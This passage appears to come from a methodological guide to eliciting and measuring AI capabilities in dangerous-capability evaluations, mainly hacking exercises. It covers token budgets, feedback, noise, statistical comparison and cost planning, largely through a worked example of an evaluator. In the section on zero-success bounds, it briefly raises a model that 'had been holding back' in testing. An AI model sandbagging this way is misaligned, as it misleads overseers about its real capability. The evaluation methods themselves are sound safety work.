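| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
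| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| AISI's hacking exercises | 71 | Not estimated | 50 million | Not estimated |
| The Last Ones (an attack on a simulated company network) | 1 | Not estimated | 100 million | Not estimated |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because most of the improvement comes below the budget from which McFadyen and colleagues measured gains.

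On SWE-Bench Pro, few runs would have used a larger token budget. Of the runs without feedback, 92 per cent ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 8 per cent because it ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have made better use of the budget.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks that could be analysed this way (The Last Ones could not, because it is a single task). Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark but HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent. A comparison at a small budget can therefore miss much of the improvement in newer models.

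The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same budget. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those three benchmarks, ten runs beat one only near the top of the budget range, because at smaller budgets each run was too short to make enough progress. Newer models tended to gain less from the split, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

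The HealthBench gain is the least trustworthy of these. A language model graded the answers, and any run that scored above a fixed threshold counted as a success. McFadyen and colleagues found that the grader scored answers too high about as often as too low, and they argue that these errors cancel out. They do in an average, but not when one success in ten runs is enough, because a score that is too high can create a success that an overly low score on another run can't cancel.

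### Who checks the answer

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The benefit of feedback varied by task. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it, while on SWE-Bench Pro it raised them by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

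Feedback on an exam question lets the model eliminate wrong answers, which nobody could do with a question whose answer is unknown. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a model can still work through a short list of plausible answers to the remaining questions. Feedback reveals much less in a hacking exercise, where a flag is too long to guess. A real intruder can also usually see whether he has got in.

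An evaluator should therefore give the model the feedback that the actor in her claim would have. For the criminal group, that means confirming when a flag is correct. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen would need laboratory work to learn whether the instructions were right, so instant feedback in a biology test would overstate what that person could do. AISI likewise finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

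The scoring rule raises the same issue. McFadyen and colleagues scored each run by its best answer, even if the model had no feedback and later submitted a worse one. When they scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models kept a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

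Pass@k also gives credit for the best attempt, which Chen and colleagues describe as letting an oracle choose among the *k* samples. Their best version of Codex solved 37.7 per cent of short programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and tests to identify a working one, it solved 77.5 per cent. When they picked one of the 100 without the tests, using the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens, it solved 44.5 per cent. A user who can't check the answers therefore gets only a small part of the gain measured by pass@100.

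### Telling a plateau from a cap

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from their private hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the tokens used:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, *b*, but takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens might score 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. The line has to flatten eventually, since no score can pass 100 per cent, but it hadn't within the tested range. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to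 measure success rates precisely and that other kinds of task may behave differently.

If a score stops rising, the model may have reached a plateau, where more compute no longer helps in that set-up. If the runs stop while the score is still rising, the evaluator has only found her own cap. McFadyen and colleagues tell the two apart by the slope at the end of the curve. Where *y*(*T*) is the score in percentage points at the largest budget *T*, they calculate

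*g* = [*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which is the growth rate per tenfold increase in tokens, and call it a plateau if *g* is below 1. The finding that all ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises rests on this rule. By the same rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench and all six had reached a plateau on HealthBench.

A threshold of 1 is low, since it corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 71 exercises and five runs each, one success adds 0.28 points, so two late successes are enough to count as growth. On FrontierMath, one is enough. The finding on the hacking exercises is more convincing than the rule alone would make it, because all ten models showed the same pattern and AISI had already seen late successes there.

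A flat curve needs checking too, because something other than tokens may be stopping the runs. The evaluator should count how many failed runs ended at the token limit, a time limit or a turn limit, and how many ended because the model gave up or repeated itself. If many hit a limit, she can raise it for a sample of exercises. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models, shows how much this can matter. The agent Kimi K3 scored 0.184 in 45 minutes and 0.541 in 180. It needed the time to try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty. (The two sets of runs also differed in some other respects.)

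Even a real plateau applies only to one model in one set-up, and a better scaffold may move it. Knowing how a developer trained the model may not help predict where the plateau lies. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training, which makes dangerous-capability tests much harder. AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

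### Reporting the whole curve

Testing at a single budget can even distort estimates of how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI bases its horizon on a success rate of 80 per cent, whereas METR uses 50. AISI stopped the runs at 2.5 million tokens and acknowledged that this limit led it to underestimate what the models could do.

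In July, AISI re-estimated the horizons at several token budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the small budget reduced their measured horizons most.

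Readers can't correct for this if they don't know the budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 omitted the token limit and 34 omitted the number of runs per task.

A curve takes little more work to produce than a single score. The evaluator runs every exercise with the largest budget and records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. This may slightly understate scores at small budgets, because a model told it has few tokens may work faster.

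Her 100 development runs give these results:

| Token budget | Runs that had found the flag |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 30 |
| 5 million | 37 |
| 10 million | 43 |
| 25 million | 51 |
| 50 million | 56 |

The score rose by 5 points over the last doubling, and 18 of the 44 failed runs ended at the token limit, so the limit is capping the score. She had written down a maximum cost per run in advance, and that sum buys 50 million tokens, so she will keep the limit there and report that the score was still rising. For the test set, she plans five runs per exercise, with correct flags confirmed, so that she can report pass@1 for a target that allows one attempt and pass@5 for one that the group can reset.

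At 2.5 million tokens, the development runs' score of 30 per cent would have seemed to support her claim that the group couldn't get past 40 per cent. At 50 million tokens, which the group could also afford, the same runs are clear evidence against that claim.

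## Separating real gains from noise

The evaluator's model solved 38 per cent of the development exercises on the first pass and succeeded in 56 per cent of her latest development runs. Part of that rise may be luck. Repeating the same runs would give different results, a different set of 20 exercises might be harder, and she chose the prompt that happened to score highest. To find out whether her elicitation worked, she needs to know how much a score can change while the model's ability stays the same.

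### Where the noise comes from

Because a model chooses its tokens partly at random, two runs at the same exercise differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this by running three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of several configurations, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With the same noise per task, the standard deviation on a 60-task test would be about 4.3 points.

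Closed models' scores also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Differences between tiers of models were 0.05 or more.

The choice of tasks adds noise that repeated runs can't reveal, because every run uses the same tasks. For example, the longer time-horizon estimates for hacking in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and six others might have been easier or harder. AISI therefore randomly resamples both tasks and runs from its data 1,000 times, recalculates the horizon each time and shows the spread.

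Grader error can shift a score in one direction, which no amount of averaging corrects. If a grader wrongly passes a share *f* of failures and wrongly rejects a share *m* of successes, a model with a true success rate of *p* will appear to have a rate of

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If a model's true success rate is 2 per cent and the grader wrongly passes 3 per cent of failures, the score will be about 5 per cent, and three in five of the apparent successes will be false. Rare successes therefore need checking by hand. METR's review of AI-written code showed how much an automated grader can let through. Comparing a submitted flag with the correct one leaves much less room for error.

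### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Identical requests can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes its most probable token. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number in a batch affects the order in which its computers add numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model takes.

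tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines, in which the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. An outside evaluator can't make that repair to someone else's service.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that a temperature of zero still removes most of the variation on short questions. Zero temperature did not do this in the long runs that Bjarnason and colleagues studied. In one pair of these runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

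Lowering the temperature can also hurt performance. With a simple scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero. An evaluator trying to elicit a model's best performance should use the temperature that produces it and deal with the noise in other ways.

### When the model itself changes

A provider can alter a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then withdrew it within four days, all under the same name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) looked for such changes by tracking a label that OpenAI attaches to its answers to identify the configuration behind them. Across 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name was stable enough to identify a single configuration,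 including dated versions that customers would expect to stay fixed. A new label may reflect different servers rather than different weights, so the result doesn't show how often the models' abilities changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked the models' behaviour instead. They queried 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, nearly all in open-weight models. This is some reassurance about closed models, but few closed models reveal the token probabilities the method needs.

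Test results can differ substantially between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed the simulated network called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The developer has agreed to keep the model version fixed, and the evaluator can check this cheaply with B3IT, a method from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that needs only the text of the model's answers. B3IT looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two outputs, then sends those prompts at intervals. Even a tiny change to the model visibly shifts the split. The evaluator should also alternate between the set-ups she is comparing, so that any change in the model affects both.

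### The variance of a mean score

Let *p*ᵢ be the model's true success rate on task *i*. These rates differ from task to task, with a between-task variance of σ_b². On any one task, a single run scores 0 or 1, with variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the average of this over all tasks is the within-task variance, σ_w². If the evaluator draws *n* tasks at random and runs each one *k* times, the variance of her mean score is

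(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*) / *n*.

Its square root is the standard error, and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent interval.

More runs per task reduce only the variance from randomness between runs, while more tasks also reduce the variance from differences between tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Going from one run per task to two cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds. Each doubling of the number of tasks halves the variance.

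If an evaluator has a fixed total of *B* = *nk* runs, with *k* runs on each of *n* tasks, the variance of the score is σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/*B*, where σ_b² is the between-task variance and σ_w² is the within-task variance. The second term is the same however she divides the runs, so she gets the most precise score by using as many different tasks as she can. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

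The evaluator's 100 development runs consisted of five runs on each of 20 exercises. She estimates from the results a between-task variance of 0.17 and a within-task variance of 0.09, and can work out what other ways of dividing 100 runs among exercises would have achieved.

| Exercises | Runs of each | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18 points |
| 20 | 5 | 9.6 points |
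| 50 | 2 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.1 points |

Her single-attempt score of 56 per cent therefore has a 95 per cent interval of about 37 to 75 per cent. This includes 40 per cent, so the score is weaker evidence against her claim about the criminal group than it first appeared. However, she needed the repeats to measure pass@5, and that result is stronger evidence. The model solved 15 of the 20 exercises at least once, which gives an interval of about 53 to 89 per cent, all of it above 40 per cent.

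If she had treated the 100 runs as independent, she would have calculated a standard error of 5 points, about half the right figure. Mustahsan and colleagues include that shortcut among their formulas, but Miller warns against it because repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The safe method is to average the runs of each exercise, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of exercises.

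Repeating each question helps more for some models and tasks than for others. Mustahsan and colleagues ran questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, 64 times each. Differences between tasks accounted for 77 per cent of the variance for GPT-5 on the easiest level, but only 30 per cent for GPT-4o on the hardest. A single run therefore gives little information about how GPT-4o performs on any one question at the hardest level.

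Task noise also disappears if the claim concerns only the tasks tested, as when someone wants to know whether a model can break into one particular program. But the evaluator's claim is about "exercises like these", so she has to count both kinds of noise.

The formula gives another reason to leave the temperature unchanged. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Miller calculates that, if success rates are spread evenly, setting the temperature to zero triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Noise between runs becomes noise between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce.

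### Comparing two set-ups

To find out whether a new prompt helps, the evaluator should run the old and new prompts on the same exercises. An easy set then raises both scores, and most of the effect cancels when she subtracts one from the other. For each exercise she takes the difference *d*ᵢ between the two average scores. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ divided by √*n*. In terms of the two set-ups, A and B, the variance of the mean difference is

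[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*,

so pairing helps more the more closely they agree on which exercises are hard.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and averaging over many runs help on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without either method. Using one of them lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

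Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing removes much of the task noise, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the run noise that remains. Wang found that, across many benchmarks, run noise was usually larger than task noise in paired comparisons. Repeats are therefore more valuable for comparing set-ups than for measuring one score. Using the same number of runs on new exercises would be at least as good, but the evaluator has only 60 exercises in her test set.

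With a single run per exercise, she can use McNemar's test, which ignores every exercise on which the set-ups had the same result. If *a* exercises were solved only by the new set-up and *b* only by the old, the test calculates

(|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

and calls the difference significant at the 5 per cent level if the result is above 3.84. Suppose the new set-up alone solves 12 of the 60 exercises and the old one alone solves 5. The new one leads by almost 12 points, but the formula gives only 2.1. A lead of that size could easily be luck.

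She should also look at the difference on each task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on one of them. A lead that depends on one task may disappear when the tasks change.

### Tasks that come in groups

Three exercises built around the same vulnerable program give less information than three unrelated ones, because a model that understands the program may solve all three. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much scores within a group of related questions vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

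If scores within groups of equal size *m* have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the evaluator's 60 test exercises came in 20 groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would double, and she would have the precision of 30 independent exercises. Keeping near-copies in the same set stopped her development work from leaking into the test, but it also made such groups more likely. The correction becomes unreliable with few groups. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that clustered intervals were then too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

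### The luck of the winner

Suppose 16 prompts all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and an evaluator scores each of them once on its own set of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 8.8 points better than it is. With 100 prompts, the average overestimate rises to 12.5 points.

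A search normally scores all its prompts on the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller. An easy set of tasks raises all 16 scores together, so only the noise that differs between prompts can affect which one wins. If the within-task variance is like the evaluator's, that noise is 3 points and the winner's score is about 5.3 points too high. If different prompts suit different tasks, some of the task noise returns, and the bias lies between 5.3 points and what it would be if each prompt were scored on a separate set of tasks.

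In her own search, the best of nine prompts scored 15 points higher than the starting prompt on 40 shared exercises. If all nine had been equally good, run noise alone would have made the winner look about 7 points better than it was, on average.

A fresh test set removes this bias. The winner's score in the search is μ + *e*, where μ is its true success rate and *e* is the error. The search favours prompts with a high μ or a high *e*, so the winner's error is positive on average. On new exercises the winner scores μ + *e*′, where *e*′ averages zero because it had no influence on the choice. The winner of the 16 equal prompts would therefore average 50 per cent on new exercises. Running the winner again on the old exercises would remove only the luck of the original runs, because the prompt might still happen to suit those exercises better than others.

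Aali and colleagues followed this rule in a BFRS search of about the same size. They ran 16 trials, scored on at most 100 validation questions, and used separate questions for the final scores. An evaluator loses this protection by testing several finalists on the test set and reporting the best, because errors in the test scores then influence the choice. Repeating the final test and keeping the best result has the same effect.

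Testing many differences for significance creates a similar problem. At the usual 5 per cent level, 20 independent comparisons between equally good set-ups have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which is safe but misses many real differences. Aali and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on the p-values of all *m* comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/*m*, and accepts that finding and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing one comparison in advance,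 her final set-up against her baseline on all 60 exercises. If she later finds a large gain on, say, the cryptography exercises, she should report it as a result to test again.

### When the model never succeeds

If a model fails an exercise 30 times out of 30, the usual formula gives a success rate of zero with a standard error of zero, as if failure were certain. But a model with a true success rate of *p* will fail *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

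*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 runs this is 9.5 per cent. A handy approximation is 3/*n*, which gives 10 per cent.

A rate of that size matters if an attacker can keep trying. Thirty failures don't rule out a success rate of 5 per cent per run, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 50 runs is 92 per cent. The evaluator's model failed all five runs on five of her development exercises, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent for a single exercise, she would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost $2,990.

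The bound accounts only for chance variation in the set-up she used. The model might succeed at once with a better prompt, or if it had been holding back and stopped doing so. The runs must also be independent attempts at the same exercise. Thirty failures on 30 different exercises put an upper bound on the average success rate across exercises of that kind, but the model might still solve a few others every time.

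The normal approximation is poor for small samples even when there are some successes. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. For simple success counts, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which never has zero width and was used for the pass@5 range above.

### The test result

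The evaluator now runs her original baseline and her final set-up on the 60 test exercises. She alternates between them, running each five times per exercise with the same limit of 50 million tokens. The 600 runs cost $6,000. The baseline succeeds in 90 of its 300 runs, or 30 per cent, and the final set-up in 117, or 39 per cent.

For each exercise she subtracts the baseline's average from the final set-up's. The mean difference is 0.09 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.30, so the standard error is 0.30/√60 = 0.039. The gain is 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 16.6 points. Only two pairs of near-copies ended up in the test set, so clustering hardly changes the interval.

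Her elicitation probably helped, though the true gain could be very small. If the test exercises are about as noisy as the development ones, she can estimate how other designs would have done with the same 9-point gain.

| Design | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Paired, five runs per exercise | 1.4 to 16.6 |
| Five runs per exercise, ignoring the pairing | −6 to 24 |
| Paired, one run per exercise | −3 to 21 |
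| Paired, unlimited runs per exercise | 3 to 15 |

She could not have told the gain from noise without the pairing or the repeats. But even with unlimited runs, the interval would have been 12 points wide, because she has only 60 exercises.

Both set-ups did worse than in development, where the baseline scored 38 per cent and the later runs scored 56 per cent. She had not tuned the baseline to the development exercises, so its drop suggests that the test exercises are somewhat harder or that chance lowered its score. The final set-up fell further, by 17 points, as one would expect if she had partly fitted it to the development exercises. But the 56 per cent had a standard error of almost 10 points, so chance could also explain the larger drop.

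The score is less certain than the gain because pairing doesn't reduce the score's uncertainty. Under the same assumption about noise, the interval for the 39 per cent score is about 28 to 50 per cent. For targets that allow only one attempt, the score can neither confirm nor refute her claim that the group could not get past 40 per cent.

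## Planning the cost in queries

The evaluator has spent $13,290 of her $20,000: $6,000 on the final test, $4,800 on the search and $2,490 on everything else in development. She kept the search small. A wider search could have used up the money before the final test. She could have seen that risk by working out the cost before her first run.

### Counting the runs

An evaluation needs runs for the baseline, the search and the final test. Suppose the evaluator makes *b* passes through *n* development exercises, tries *m* candidates *r* times on each of those exercises, and finally tests *g* set-ups *k* times on each of *t* test exercises. The total number of runs is

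*bn* + *mnr* + *gtk*.

If she had planned to score 16 prompts once on every development exercise, the plan would have looked like this:

| Stage | Calculation | Runs | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two development passes | 2 × 100 | 200 | $2,000 |
| Search | 16 × 100 × 1 | 1,600 | $16,000 |
| Final test | 2 × 60 × 5 | 600 | $6,000 |
| Total | | 2,400 | $24,000 |

This is $4,000 over budget. She should cut the search rather than the test, because the test has to be large enough to give the precision she needs for her claim. With $8,000 set aside for the test and the development passes, she can afford 1,200 search runs.

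### From runs to dollars

The price of a run depends on what kinds of tokens it uses. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of one call to a model as

(*I* − *R* − *W*)*p*_I + *Rp*_R + *Wp*_W + *Op*_O,

where *I* is the number of input tokens, *R* the number of those that the provider read from a cache, *W* the number it wrote to the cache, *O* the number of output tokens, and each *p* the matching price. The cache stores the provider's calculations for text it has already processed, which in a long run makes up most of the tokens.

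Pricing every token at the output rate can make an estimate far too high. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley explains that one commentator did this when he put the cost of each of AISI's 100-million-token attempts with Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. The output rate was $125 per million tokens. At the input rate of $25, the same tokens would cost $2,500. Crosley quotes a later AISI figure of roughly $85 for a run of that length with a model from Anthropic's Opus 4 series.

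AISI reports that runs of its shorter exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. The evaluator's $10 is a realistic average, but a harder set of exercises would cost more. In the programming data that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, an attempt cost $4.38 on average for tasks that agents rarely solved and $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. A pilot used to estimate costs should therefore include the same share of hard exercises as the full set.

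Elicitation can make runs more expensive. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a GEPA search that took 240 runs and about 40 million tokens. The improved prompt used 32 per cent more tokens per question than the original, though the comparison covered only six questions. If the evaluator's final set-up also cost 32 per cent more, its 300 test runs would cost $3,960 instead of $3,000.

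An evaluator should also check her scaffold's cost figures against the provider's bill. For one run of a whole benchmark, the published cost was $1,789.67, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $180.13 from the token logs. The logs suggest that the published figure counted the cached tokens twice.

### From runs to days

If a run takes *h* hours and the service allows *p* runs at once, *N* runs take *Nh*/(24*p*) days. If each run takes two hours and the service allows five at once, the 2,400-run plan would take 40 days, but the evaluator has only 28, including weekends.

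Some services limit tokens per minute as well as simultaneous runs. Bowley reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that AISI's best 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 took around ten hours. That is about 170,000 tokens a minute, so five such runs at once would need more than 800,000.

### Success per dollar

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (July 2026) compared spending limits in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran language models on 39 Cybench exercises, three times each, and usually stopped a run once it had cost $2.10. They then checked the records to see which runs would have succeeded under a limit of $0.80.

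| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success with the full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

With the lower limit, Claude Opus 4.8 would have looked much weaker than DeepSeek v4 Flash. GPT-5.5 would have lost little, because it solved most exercises within that limit.

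Kassianik and colleagues also report a cost of $1.16 per solved exercise for GPT-5.5. They divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of exercises solved in one round. Dividing the same total by the number of successful runs gives about $0.39. Irregular calls this second measure, which includes the cost of failed attempts, cost per success. On the evaluator's final test, it was $33 for the baseline and $26 for the improved set-up.

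A low cost per success can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved exercise in the main comparison, $0.42, because it refused almost immediately in 106 of its 117 runs. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs, which cost $1.64 in total. A few pilot runs would reveal such refusals before an evaluator commits her budget. The dollar figures leave out servers and staff time.

AISI suggests plotting the cost per success at several token limits. The cost is high when the limit is too low for many runs to succeed, falls as the limit increases, and eventually rises again as failing runs use up more tokens. The lowest point is an economical place to set the limit. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost per success matters most for attackers with little money who target many systems and need only some of the attacks to work. An attacker with one valuable target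 would keep paying well past the lowest point, so an evaluator simulating that attacker should set the limit well above it.

### Halving the field

Successive halving saves money by spending little on weak candidates. In the version in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the evaluator scores every candidate on a few questions, keeps the better half, doubles the number of questions and repeats until one candidate remains. With 16 prompts, the evaluator's search would take four rounds:

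| Round | Prompts | Exercises per prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | | | 792 |

The search now costs $7,920 instead of $16,000, which brings the whole plan to $15,920. It also takes 26.5 days, just inside her 28.

Srinivasan and Menzies measured the savings by replaying old results from 34 agent runs on 48 programming tasks. Those runs had cost about $5,400 in total. Successive halving needed only $354, or 6.6 per cent of that, to make an acceptable choice 80 per cent of the time. That standard is loose, because a choice was acceptable if the agent was within a cost limit and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish its score from that of the best such agent. With a quarter of the full budget, halving picked the actual best only 60.5 per cent of the time, although its choices scored on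 average just 1.4 points below the best. The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance. Without that knowledge and with a tenth of the full budget, halving overspent every time, by $3 on average.

The 34 runs included very different models, which are easier to tell apart than 16 prompts for the same model. Suppose one of the evaluator's prompts has a true success rate 10 points above that of the other 15, which are equal, and run noise is as she measured it. A full search picks the best prompt about 92 per cent of the time, and halving about 78 per cent. Most of the extra risk comes from the first round, when the best prompt has a 14 per cent chance of being eliminated after 12 exercises. If its advantage is only 5 points, the full search finds it 48 per cent of the time and halving 40 per cent, so neither is reliable.

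Halving may also underrate some kinds of prompt. A prompt that helps only on the hardest exercises shows no advantage in an easy first round, so the 12 exercises should cover every level of difficulty. The evaluator should also not shorten the early runs to save more queries, because a prompt that makes the model explore before it attacks may look worse until late in a run.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, scored the first ten scaffolds on all 300 questions and later ones on 60, then used successive halving to choose among them. This took about half the runs of a full search and gave slightly higher average test scores. Without the final halving, scores were 1.7 points lower. But the experiments used a small open model and mostly question-answering tasks, and each had only three repeats. The saving in money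 was also smaller than the saving in runs. In one of the two search programs, the method used 52 per cent of the runs but 65 per cent of the tokens, and the better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per question.

Luo and colleagues' results support giving every candidate the same exercises. In replays, using a shared set of informative questions ranked closely matched scaffolds correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when each scaffold got its own selection. They also reused earlier results instead of rerunning the same question. If the evaluator did this, her search would need only 496 runs, but any luck in a prompt's early results would also affect its later scores.

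Another way to save queries is to stop the whole search once further improvement looks unlikely. In one test by Srinivasan and Menzies, this cut the share of the budget used by 16 percentage points, but the share of acceptable choices fell from 76 to 61 per cent.

### Fewer exercises

Exercises that every candidate solves, or that none does, don't help the evaluator choose between candidates. The information in an exercise with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50 per cent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks but largely preserved the ranking of agents.

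It did not preserve their scores as well, and Ndzomga advises against the method for claims about absolute capability. The evaluator could use it in her search but not in her final test. Of the 20 exercises she ran five times each, the model solved only two between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and it never solved five others. Even in the search, the filter could hide the most important discovery she could make, that a better scaffold lets the model solve those five. Srinivasan and Menzies add that an estimate based on exercises of middling difficulty can understate the cost of the full set by 20 per cent.

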